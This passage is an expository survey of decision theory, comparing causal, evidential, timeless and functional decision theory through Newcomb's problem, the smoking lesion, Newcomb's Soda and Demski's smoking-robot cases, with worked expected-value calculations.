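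Other defenders of CDT deny that there is a counterexample. Armendt (2019), in *Causal decision theory and decision instability*, offers what he calls the Simple Response and holds that instability is not a problem for the theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. Causalists who take both boxes do already accept that the right act can be terrible news. But by CDT's own calculation, taking both boxes is still the better choice after someone has decided to do it, whereas shooting is not the better choice after someone has decided to shoot.

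The opposite strategy is to amend EDT. *Egan and Agents* treats the smoking and shooting cases together as a dilemma for the two theories. It proposes a test for when the evidence from an act misleads the agent. If it does, the agent uses made-up, equal conditional credences in EDT's formula. In the smoking case, the formula then treats cancer as equally likely whether or not she smokes, so the amended EDT recommends smoking.

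### The chewing gum problem

Egan ended his paper by hoping for a third theory that would succeed where EDT and CDT fail. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions this hope and offers a candidate. He wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but agrees with CDT in medical cases. The tickle defence didn't meet this requirement, because Eells had concluded that it leads an evidentialist to take both boxes.

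Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and people tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches common sense. In his story, a study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A second study finds that most chewers have a gene called CGTA, and gives these death rates:

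| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum protects both groups. Saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that cause the abscesses, and the people most at risk have an evolved tendency to chew. Gum is therefore like the eggs Benedict in Skyrms's story, except that it also helps people without the gene.

The two studies don't quite fit together. No mixture of carriers and non-carriers could give chewers a death rate above 89 percent or abstainers one below 11 percent. The first study's figures must be rough, and EDT needs an assumption about how common the gene is in each group. If 90 percent of chewers and 10 percent of abstainers have it, then

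P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

P(death | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

EDT advises against gum because the death rate is 61 percentage points higher among people who chew it. CDT uses the same probability of having the gene whether or not you chew. If that probability is 50 percent, the chance of death is 48.5 percent with gum and 55 percent without it. CDT recommends gum at any other probability too, because chewing lowers the death rate by 10 points for carriers and 3 points for everyone else.

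### Newcomb's Soda

A gene is present from birth, so if an evidentialist resolves years in advance to avoid gum, her resolution may already be evidence of whether she has the gene. Yudkowsky's second case removes this complication by introducing the common cause only shortly before the choice.

You are about to take part in a double-blind trial of two sodas. A pseudo-random procedure assigns each soda to half the participants. The Chocolate Soda creates a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda creates a strong desire for vanilla. These desires are entirely subconscious, so you feel no "tickle" and can discover yours only by seeing which ice cream you choose afterwards. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90 percent of the people who chose chocolate had drunk the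 Chocolate Soda, and 90 percent of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000 |

EDT recommends chocolate and CDT recommends vanilla. The expected values under EDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, where they are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

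If an evidentialist can bind herself to a flavour before the trial, she prefers vanilla, because her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. She would pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from choosing chocolate later. She could answer that choosing chocolate is better news after she drinks the soda than before. Yudkowsky replies that the payment for each flavour is the same whenever she decides, so she shouldn't need to pay for a commitment. He applies the same standard to CDT in Newcomb's problem, where a causalist would bind himself to one box before the prediction but takes both boxes afterwards.

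Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and three took one, but all four ended up choosing vanilla, including one who had first said chocolate. The sample is tiny, but the three friends' combination of one box and vanilla doesn't fit Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal utility together. That suggestion would explain why someone might take one box, with a million dollars at stake, and still smoke. But the soda problem has the same stakes as Newcomb's, so any weight on evidential utility above one part in 800 favours one box and chocolate, and any lower weight favours two boxes and vanilla.

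### How timeless decision theory separates the cases

Yudkowsky introduces timeless decision theory (TDT) with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in each, but you haven't worked out the answer. You still expect the two screens to match, although neither calculator affects the other. On an ordinary causal graph, once you know everything about the machines, you should learn nothing about one screen from seeing the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both screens.

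An agent who follows TDT treats her decision as the result of a calculation and asks what would follow if that calculation had a different result. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulated her, the same calculation produced both the prediction and her choice. She gets $1,000,000 if the result is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes", so she takes one box.

The gene does not carry out anyone's calculation, but it could influence which calculation a person carries out, and Yudkowsky works through this possibility. If everyone who had read the research reasoned alike, they would all make the same choice and the correlation would disappear, so he imagines two kinds of people. Non-carriers use a procedure E, which follows EDT and leads them to avoid gum. Carriers use a procedure X, which leads them to chew it. One man, Louie, doesn't know which kind he is.

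In the graph for this story, arrows run from the gene to the abscesses and the choice, and from E and X to the choice but not to the gene. If X recommended avoiding gum, carriers would still have the gene, and their death rate would rise from 89 to 99 percent. If E recommended chewing, the death rate for non-carriers would fall from 11 to 8 percent. So Louie has reason to chew whichever procedure he is using. The same reasoning favours vanilla in the soda problem, because no decision procedure affects which soda the trial assigns.

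Yudkowsky also uses the graph to explain what he thinks is wrong with the other two theories. A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably lack the gene" imagines her procedure giving one answer for her and another for every other carrier. A causalist in Newcomb's problem makes the same mistake when he imagines taking one box while an exact simulation of him takes two. Yudkowsky admits that all deliberation involves imagining impossible worlds, since a fixed procedure can have only one result, but he objects to imagining worlds that the agent already knows are impossible. Causalists can answer that they are asking what a physical act would cause, and that a mismatch with the simulation is a harmless by-product of the question.

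### Why functional decision theory smokes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop the idea further in *Functional Decision Theory*. In functional decision theory (FDT), a decision is the act that a fixed mathematical function returns, given the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

Their smoking lesion gives 99 percent of its carriers a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of other people. Smoking is worth $1,000, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent with an overall chance p of cancer compares

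Smoke: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refrain: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

The value of p is the same in both lines because the lesion does not depend on what her function returns, so she smokes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of her function, and its forecast is right 99 percent of the time for either choice. She therefore takes one box, since it is 99 percent likely to be full if she takes it alone and 1 percent likely to be full if she takes both.

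Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between the forecast and the choice subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems that compute the same function, even if neither affects the other. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. Similarly, one calculator's answer to 6288 + 1048 is a good guide to another's, even though either could malfunction. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. An agent that follows FDT uses a single rule to take one box and smoke, the combination that earns the most over repeated trials of the two problems.

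Murder Lesion is harder for FDT than the smoking case. If Mary's lesion doesn't depend on her decision function, it seems that under FDT she should leave her credence at 10 percent and shoot. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss this alleged counterexample and argue that FDT reaches the right verdict when the case is specified correctly.

Egan's story leaves out how the lesion makes people shoot. Suppose it gives them a murderous desire that they can notice. Mary is seriously thinking of killing Alfred, so she should already be about 80 percent confident that she has the lesion, and under CDT, EDT and FDT she should not shoot. Suppose instead that the lesion makes people fire on impulse, without deliberating. Then Mary's careful reasoning is no evidence that she has it, and shooting is a good bet at +4. In both versions her credence doesn't change while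 she decides, so the instability disappears. It returns if the lesion alters the way people reason and Mary cannot tell whether it has altered her own reasoning. Egan's argument therefore depends on a gap in self-knowledge, as does the smoking lesion argument against EDT.

### Do Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion deserve the same answer?

Not everyone accepts that a predictor and a lesion differ in a way that matters. Caspar Oesterheld raised the issue in a 2015 post about the chewing gum problem, and commenters on the rationality forum Less Wrong had already argued about it at length under an earlier post, *The Smoking Lesion*. One of them would take one box in Newcomb's problem and refrain from smoking. He asked the others whether they would still smoke if every smoker so far had had the lesion and developed cancer and no abstainer had, even among people who knew all about the lesion.

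An opponent replied that smoking would then have to be irresistible for carriers and unthinkable for everyone else, so there would be nothing to decide. But a carrier might spend days weighing the options before smoking, and physical causes may determine every decision in the same way. If they don't make ordinary deliberation pointless, it is hard to see why a lesion would. An agent is also no freer to depart from the pattern when a predictor is perfect than when a lesion is.

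The same commenter then rewrote Newcomb's problem to match the smoking case. The predictor decides in advance whether to put in the million, and also installs a device that subtly influences your brain. The device leads you to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. To you, the decision seems no different from any other. As in the original, people who take one box end up rich.

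FDT should recommend taking both boxes here, since the predictor's decision doesn't depend on your decision function. This is consistent, but defenders of FDT would then leave with $1,000, which is what they criticise causalists for doing in Newcomb's problem. They would have to say that the people who took one box were lucky in what the predictor had decided, just as everyone who smokes in the lesion problem says that abstainers were lucky.

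Another commenter thought the two problems differ in their causal structure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor detects and punishes your disposition to take both boxes, while a disposition to smoke is harmless and merely shares a cause with cancer. He added that if the two problems were alike, he would become more confident in taking both boxes, because the right answer about smoking is much more obvious. The demand for equal treatment thus supports CDT at least as much as it supports EDT. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) treat the problems differently. They agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since theories without that flaw, including FDT, also recommend taking one box.

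The hardest cases for this separation lie between the two problems. Suppose a predictor decides whether to fill the box by checking a single gene that is common among people who take one box. The gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it would if the gene were a lesion. If the predictor scans the whole brain and simulates it, FDT recommends taking one. A predictor might also use a questionnaire, or a few hundred genes that shape how people think, and could be equally accurate with any of these methods. EDT's advice is the same in every case because it depends only on the predictor's accuracy, and CDT's is the same because the box is already full or empty. FDT's advice has to change somewhere between the single gene and the full simulation, so its defenders need to explain when a prediction depends on the agent's decision function and when it is merely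 correlated with it.

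## Smoking robots and other cases designed to resist the tickle defence

Yudkowsky noted when discussing chewing gum that a gene can't be correlated with people's choices if everyone reasons alike. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), by the AI researcher Abram Demski, makes the same objection to the smoking lesion problem. It calls the problem ill-posed because the problem assumes that carriers are more likely to smoke, which can't be true if they all follow EDT.

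CDT has the same difficulty. In a discussion that tobytrem started on Less Wrong, one participant points out that followers of CDT always smoke, so if everyone follows CDT, smoking is no evidence of the lesion. If you are the only one who follows it, statistics about other people may not apply to you.

The Alignment Forum's reference page *Smoking Lesion* calls the problem needlessly confusing and recommends the toxoplasmosis dilemma, an equivalent problem about a parasite. The tickle defence still applies, because only the subject matter has changed.

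### Whose statistics does the agent use?

Sjölander reaches a similar conclusion by adding two variables to the causal graph of the smoking lesion. D is the decision theory a person follows, and M is her model of the population, including how smoking is related to utility. For anyone who follows EDT or CDT, D and M determine whether she smokes, so the lesion can affect her choice only through D or M. If it affects neither variable, it can cause smoking only among people who follow neither theory. MacDermott and colleagues had proposed a variable similar to D, for an agent's decision rule, in 2023.

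A mixed population of this kind is possible. Neal includes a similar requirement in Newcomb's problem. The participants may come from a narrow group, such as people who have read a book on decision theory, but the group must include people who make each choice. The correlation can then be real, though a follower of EDT still has to decide whether it applies to her.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example follow neither theory, and a newcomer who follows EDT joins them. Among the others, 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers have the lesion. If the newcomer knows that the lesion did not influence her theory or her beliefs, her chance of having it is 50 percent whatever she does. Her expected utility under EDT is then −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so she smokes.

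Followers of EDT can't reason like this under Sjölander's definition, which has them choose the act with the highest average utility among everyone in the population who does it. They therefore use the statistics for all smokers and abstain. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote if education could make everyone follow it. In this example, average utility is −40 if everyone follows CDT and −50 if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander proves that the average under CDT is never lower than under EDT, provided that people's models are correct and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts.

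In the proof, an EDT follower's model is correct if it matches the population before the policy-maker intervenes. After the intervention nobody smokes, so the model has no smokers left to describe. Sjölander admits "a touch of circularity" in the assumption and replies that the model exists before the act and helps to cause it. The reply puts the events in a consistent order, but it doesn't explain why a well-informed person would keep using statistics about smokers who reasoned differently from her.

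Under Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, each agent should maximise her own utility instead of a population average. An agent with a fully correct model of herself would know what would happen to her if she smoked, and conditioning on smoking would give her the same result as intervening to smoke. This extends the tickle defence from knowledge of a single urge to complete self-knowledge.

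### A lesion that changes the decision rule

The claim that some people must follow neither theory depends on the lesion not affecting D or M. Sjölander notes that one can add arrows from the lesion to either variable. The lesion can then influence smoking even if everyone follows EDT or CDT.

Suppose the common cause influences how people reason, like the gene in Yudkowsky's story about Louie: 80 percent of carriers but only 20 percent of non-carriers follow CDT, and everyone else follows EDT. If people can't tell which theory they themselves follow, CDT followers smoke and EDT followers abstain. As in the original figures, 400 carriers and 100 non-carriers smoke, and the evidential scores are −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining. The story is now consistent, and it violates Eells's premise that the common cause does not affect how people reason.

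The case still works only if people don't know how they themselves reason. A woman who is certain that she follows EDT should put her chance of having the lesion at 20 percent whether or not she smokes. Her evidential scores are then −16 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so EDT favours smoking. If every follower of EDT has this knowledge, they all smoke, and the correlation disappears. Knowing the rule you follow can therefore remove the evidential link between smoking and the lesion, as a tickle would, even when the lesion has altered that rule.

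### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski's "steelman" (the strongest version of an argument) makes this ignorance explicit. A factory has produced equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the others would lose 1 unit from the cost of buying something to smoke. All robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not the robot smokes. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

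| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Each robot has two parts. An epistemic module holds its beliefs about the world, and a decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to score each act. The epistemic module has no information about the utility function and can't observe the decision module's calculations. A smoke-lover therefore uses the value +10 in its calculations without knowing that it is a smoke-lover, and it can learn its type only from its own acts.

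This blocks the tickle defence even though the common cause, the robot's type, works entirely through its desires. The role of desires matters because, as Kollin notes, Ahmed denies that smoking is a genuine option for someone whose lesion doesn't work through her beliefs and desires.

The robots also explore by performing, with a small probability ε (epsilon), an act that their calculations don't favour. Without exploration, EDT would have no conditional probability to use for an act that no robot ever chose.

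If every robot smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would score smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and would start to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed and one that abstained would almost certainly survive, so they would stop. EDT robots therefore have to settle at a rate of smoking between these two extremes.

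Let the smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the other robots, who smoke at rate ε. The chance that a smoker is a smoke-lover is k/(k + 1). Nearly all robots of both types abstain, so an abstainer's chance of destruction is about one half. A smoke-lover's evidential scores are

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.5 = −50

These are equal when k is 1.5. Smoking then implies a 60 percent chance of destruction, and the extra 10 percentage points of risk cancel the pleasure of smoking. With 1,000 robots of each type and an exploration rate of 1 percent, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 of the other robots smoke. Small random errors in the robots' calculations could keep the smoke-lovers smoking at this rate.

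A commenter worked out the result for other populations. If a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers and n is below 0.9, then

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

When smoke-lovers make up more than 90 percent of the robots, abstaining is such bad news that they smoke much more often, with probability 10 − 9/n, where n is the fraction of robots that are smoke-lovers. If that fraction is 95 percent, about 53 percent of the smoke-lovers smoke.

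Under CDT, a smoke-lover's chance of destruction is 50 percent whatever it does, so it smokes, because smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50. The hunter destroys all 1,000 smoke-lovers either way, but those that follow CDT smoke first and end with about −90 each, while those that follow EDT average about −99.85. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually argue that they end up richer, but defenders of EDT can't make that argument here.

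EDT robots would also hesitate to buy information about themselves. Suppose the hunter sells a look at the list for 1 unit. Robots that are not smoke-lovers have no use for it, because they will abstain whatever it contains. Buying a look would therefore reveal that a robot is a smoke-lover, and EDT would allow a smoke-lover to buy one only if buyers were at most 59 percent likely to be smoke-lovers. CDT robots don't have this problem, but they don't need the list either, since smoke-lovers smoke without it.

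Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but he thinks their ignorance is a plausible extrapolation from existing AI systems and a fair model of one way people fail to know their own values.

### Why choosing a policy in advance does not help

Demski had expected EDT's mistakes to disappear if an agent was updateless, meaning it followed the policy it would have chosen before receiving any information. A blackmail problem shows why he expected this. An accurate predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if either your house has termites or you will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT pays.

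Suppose 1 percent of houses have termites. Someone whose policy is to pay receives the letter whenever her house has none, so she loses $1,000 in 99 percent of cases. A policy of refusing avoids this loss and doesn't make termites any more likely. An updateless follower of EDT compares these policies before any letter arrives and chooses to refuse.

No earlier state of ignorance would help the robots, because they already don't know their type. A robot that chooses a policy when it is first switched on already has its utility function, so a policy of smoking would be evidence that it is a smoke-lover.

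One commenter suggested that the robots could replace themselves with programs that follow CDT and can consult the true utility function. Another replied that the robots who don't love smoking would object. Such a robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it loves smoking, in which case its replacement would smoke, a loss of 1 unit by its present values. It would rather write its own preferences into the program, but doing so would reveal its type. The first commenter accepted this. Demski's conclusion holds for the robots as he designed them, but an engineer could also fix the problem by connecting the two modules.

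### Reversed payoffs and the magic sword

Johannes Treutlein, commenting on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, used the same ignorance to argue against CDT. In his version the robots don't mind being destroyed, but a smoke-lover that survives after smoking becomes terribly ill. Smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys, −90 to a smoke-lover that survives, and −100 to any other robot, whether or not the hunter destroys it. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

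The hunter still destroys every smoke-lover, so each would gain 10 by smoking. CDT gives smoking a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and recommends abstaining. It would recommend smoking only if more than 90 percent of robots were smoke-lovers. A smoke-lover that follows EDT can reason that only smoke-lovers would ever want to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, and smoking scores about +10.

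EDT's success here is less secure than it looks. If the robots explore and the smoke-lovers begin by smoking no more often than the others, smoking gives no evidence about a robot's type. It then scores −40 under EDT too, so the robots keep abstaining. Smoking looks worthwhile only once smoke-lovers smoke more than nine times as often as the other robots.

Another commenter defended CDT with a story about an enchanted sword. It guides good people to heroic deeds but gives evil people a lifelong itch, and nobody is sure which kind they are. A good person values taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, the same numbers as a smoke-lover's. If she believes most people are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and infer that she is good, but that feeling is a tickle, which the robots don't have.

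This is a good defence of CDT given what the robots know. But a robot's decision module does use the robot's real preferences, and EDT gets information from that fact. Treutlein himself thought the robots' calculations were inconsistent, because they allow for both types when assigning probabilities but always use their actual type's utilities. He suggested that a robot should average over both utility functions. All robots would then make the same calculation, so their acts would reveal nothing about their type. In Demski's original case, smoking would score −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke, including those that lose utility by smoking.

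Demski first tried to combine the theories by comparing each act with its alternative under the probabilities that the act itself suggests. Treutlein showed that this fails in his case. With equal numbers of each type, abstaining beats smoking by at least 40 units under the probabilities that abstaining suggests, while smoking beats abstaining by at most 10 under those that smoking suggests, so a smoke-lover still abstains.

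### What an agent learns by knowing its own strategy

Demski continued the investigation in a series of posts called *CDT=EDT?*. He was now almost ready to give up on CDT, partly because of Treutlein's example. He added a case in which a forgetful football fan can't remember which team he supports, but when he buys a mug on impulse, it is almost always his team's. He would love his team's mug and hate any other. Under CDT, each mug is probably the wrong one, so he buys nothing. Under EDT, his choosing a mug is evidence that it is the right one, so he buys one.

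Demski's next rule was to choose an act that still has the best effects once you know you have chosen it. He soon recognised this as Jeffrey's ratifiability. For a smoke-lover in the original robot case, only smoking meets this rule. In Treutlein's version, both acts can meet it. This is because a smoke-lover that knows it will smoke also knows that it will be destroyed, while one that knows it will abstain is still unsure whether it will be destroyed.

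Choosing between two ratifiable acts by their expected value can bring back the original mistake. Suppose smoke-lovers in Treutlein's version also hate being smoke-lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000 units whether or not they smoke. Smoking would then be worth −990 and abstaining about −500, because a robot that abstains might still be the other type. Abstaining scores higher because it leaves the robot unsure of its type, even though a smoke-lover would remain one either way.

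The third part of the smoking series, subtitled "Revenge of the Tickle Defense", turned ratifiability to EDT's advantage. If an agent already knows its strategy, including the probability it gives to each act, then only a random event determines which act it performs. The act provides no further evidence about the strategy's causes. Where S is the known strategy, A the act and L the agent's type or lesion,

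P(L | A, S) = P(L | S)

Once the strategy is known, the act gives no further evidence about the hidden cause, so conditioning on the act gives the same result as intervening on it. A smoke-lover that knew it would smoke except when exploring could infer its type. It would then score smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100 under both evidential and causal decision theory. A known strategy of abstaining would not be stable, because smoking would then score −40 and abstaining −50.

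Demski turned this into a proof that CDT and EDT allow the same stable strategies. The proof assumes that the agent knows its strategy, that the strategy gives every act some probability, and that only the strategy directly causes the act. The agent doesn't need to inspect its desires, because it could learn its strategy from experience or by reading its own program. The result is unwelcome for people who like EDT's usual answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take one box, because an EDT agent of this kind takes both boxes unless the predictor can foresee the random event.

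A well-designed agent that lacks this knowledge is hard to find. One commenter on the robots proposed an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission worth +100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can first run a calculation, which reduces its payoff by 10 and tells it that the chance of success is either 1 or 99 percent. A CDT agent runs the calculation, for an expected value of 34.5. The commenter thought that EDT agents would usually run it too, but would sometimes attempt the mission without it. If they always ran the calculation, an agent attempting the mission would infer that the result had been 99 percent, so attempting the mission without running the calculation would seem to be worth +89. Demski replied that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation and must condition on that too. The commenter agreed that the example failed.

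### Randomness with hidden causes

Demski found it hardest to accept the assumption that nothing except the strategy directly causes the act, which requires an agent's random choices to be free of every other influence. Suppose a wiring fault makes smoke-lovers explore 2 percent of the time and other robots only 1 percent. If all the robots know that their strategy is to abstain, two thirds of those that smoke by accident are smoke-lovers. Under EDT, smoking is then worth about −57 and abstaining about −50, so abstaining is now stable. Under CDT, smoking is still worth −40. Van Fraassen's prisoners, whose slips were correlated, had the same kind of problem.

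Demski's first defence was that an agent has to learn about causes from its own experiments. A robot with faulty wiring would find that smokers were destroyed more often and might conclude that smoking attracts the hunter. Under CDT, it should then abstain too, but only because its causal model is wrong. Demski didn't consider this defence strong.

In 2018 he tried a more general requirement, that experience should not show an agent's causal predictions to be systematically wrong. He illustrated it with a coin-matching game in which the opponent sees the agent's move before playing, so the agent always wins 0. A CDT agent may still calculate that whichever move it doesn't make would have won 1. Because it can't foresee its own move, it values each at one half, and it would turn down a guaranteed payment of one quarter to keep playing. If its causal predictions had to match what happened whenever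 it acted, it would value both moves at 0, as an EDT agent does.

This requirement applies only to acts that an agent goes on performing. An EDT agent that always pays the blackmailer never learns what would happen under a policy of refusing, so its experience can't correct the advice to pay. Demski added a note to his proof saying that a discussion of the blackmail problem had made him much less optimistic about the argument. That paying does nothing about termites seemed to be a real causal fact that an agent could not learn from the kind of experiments his proof allowed.
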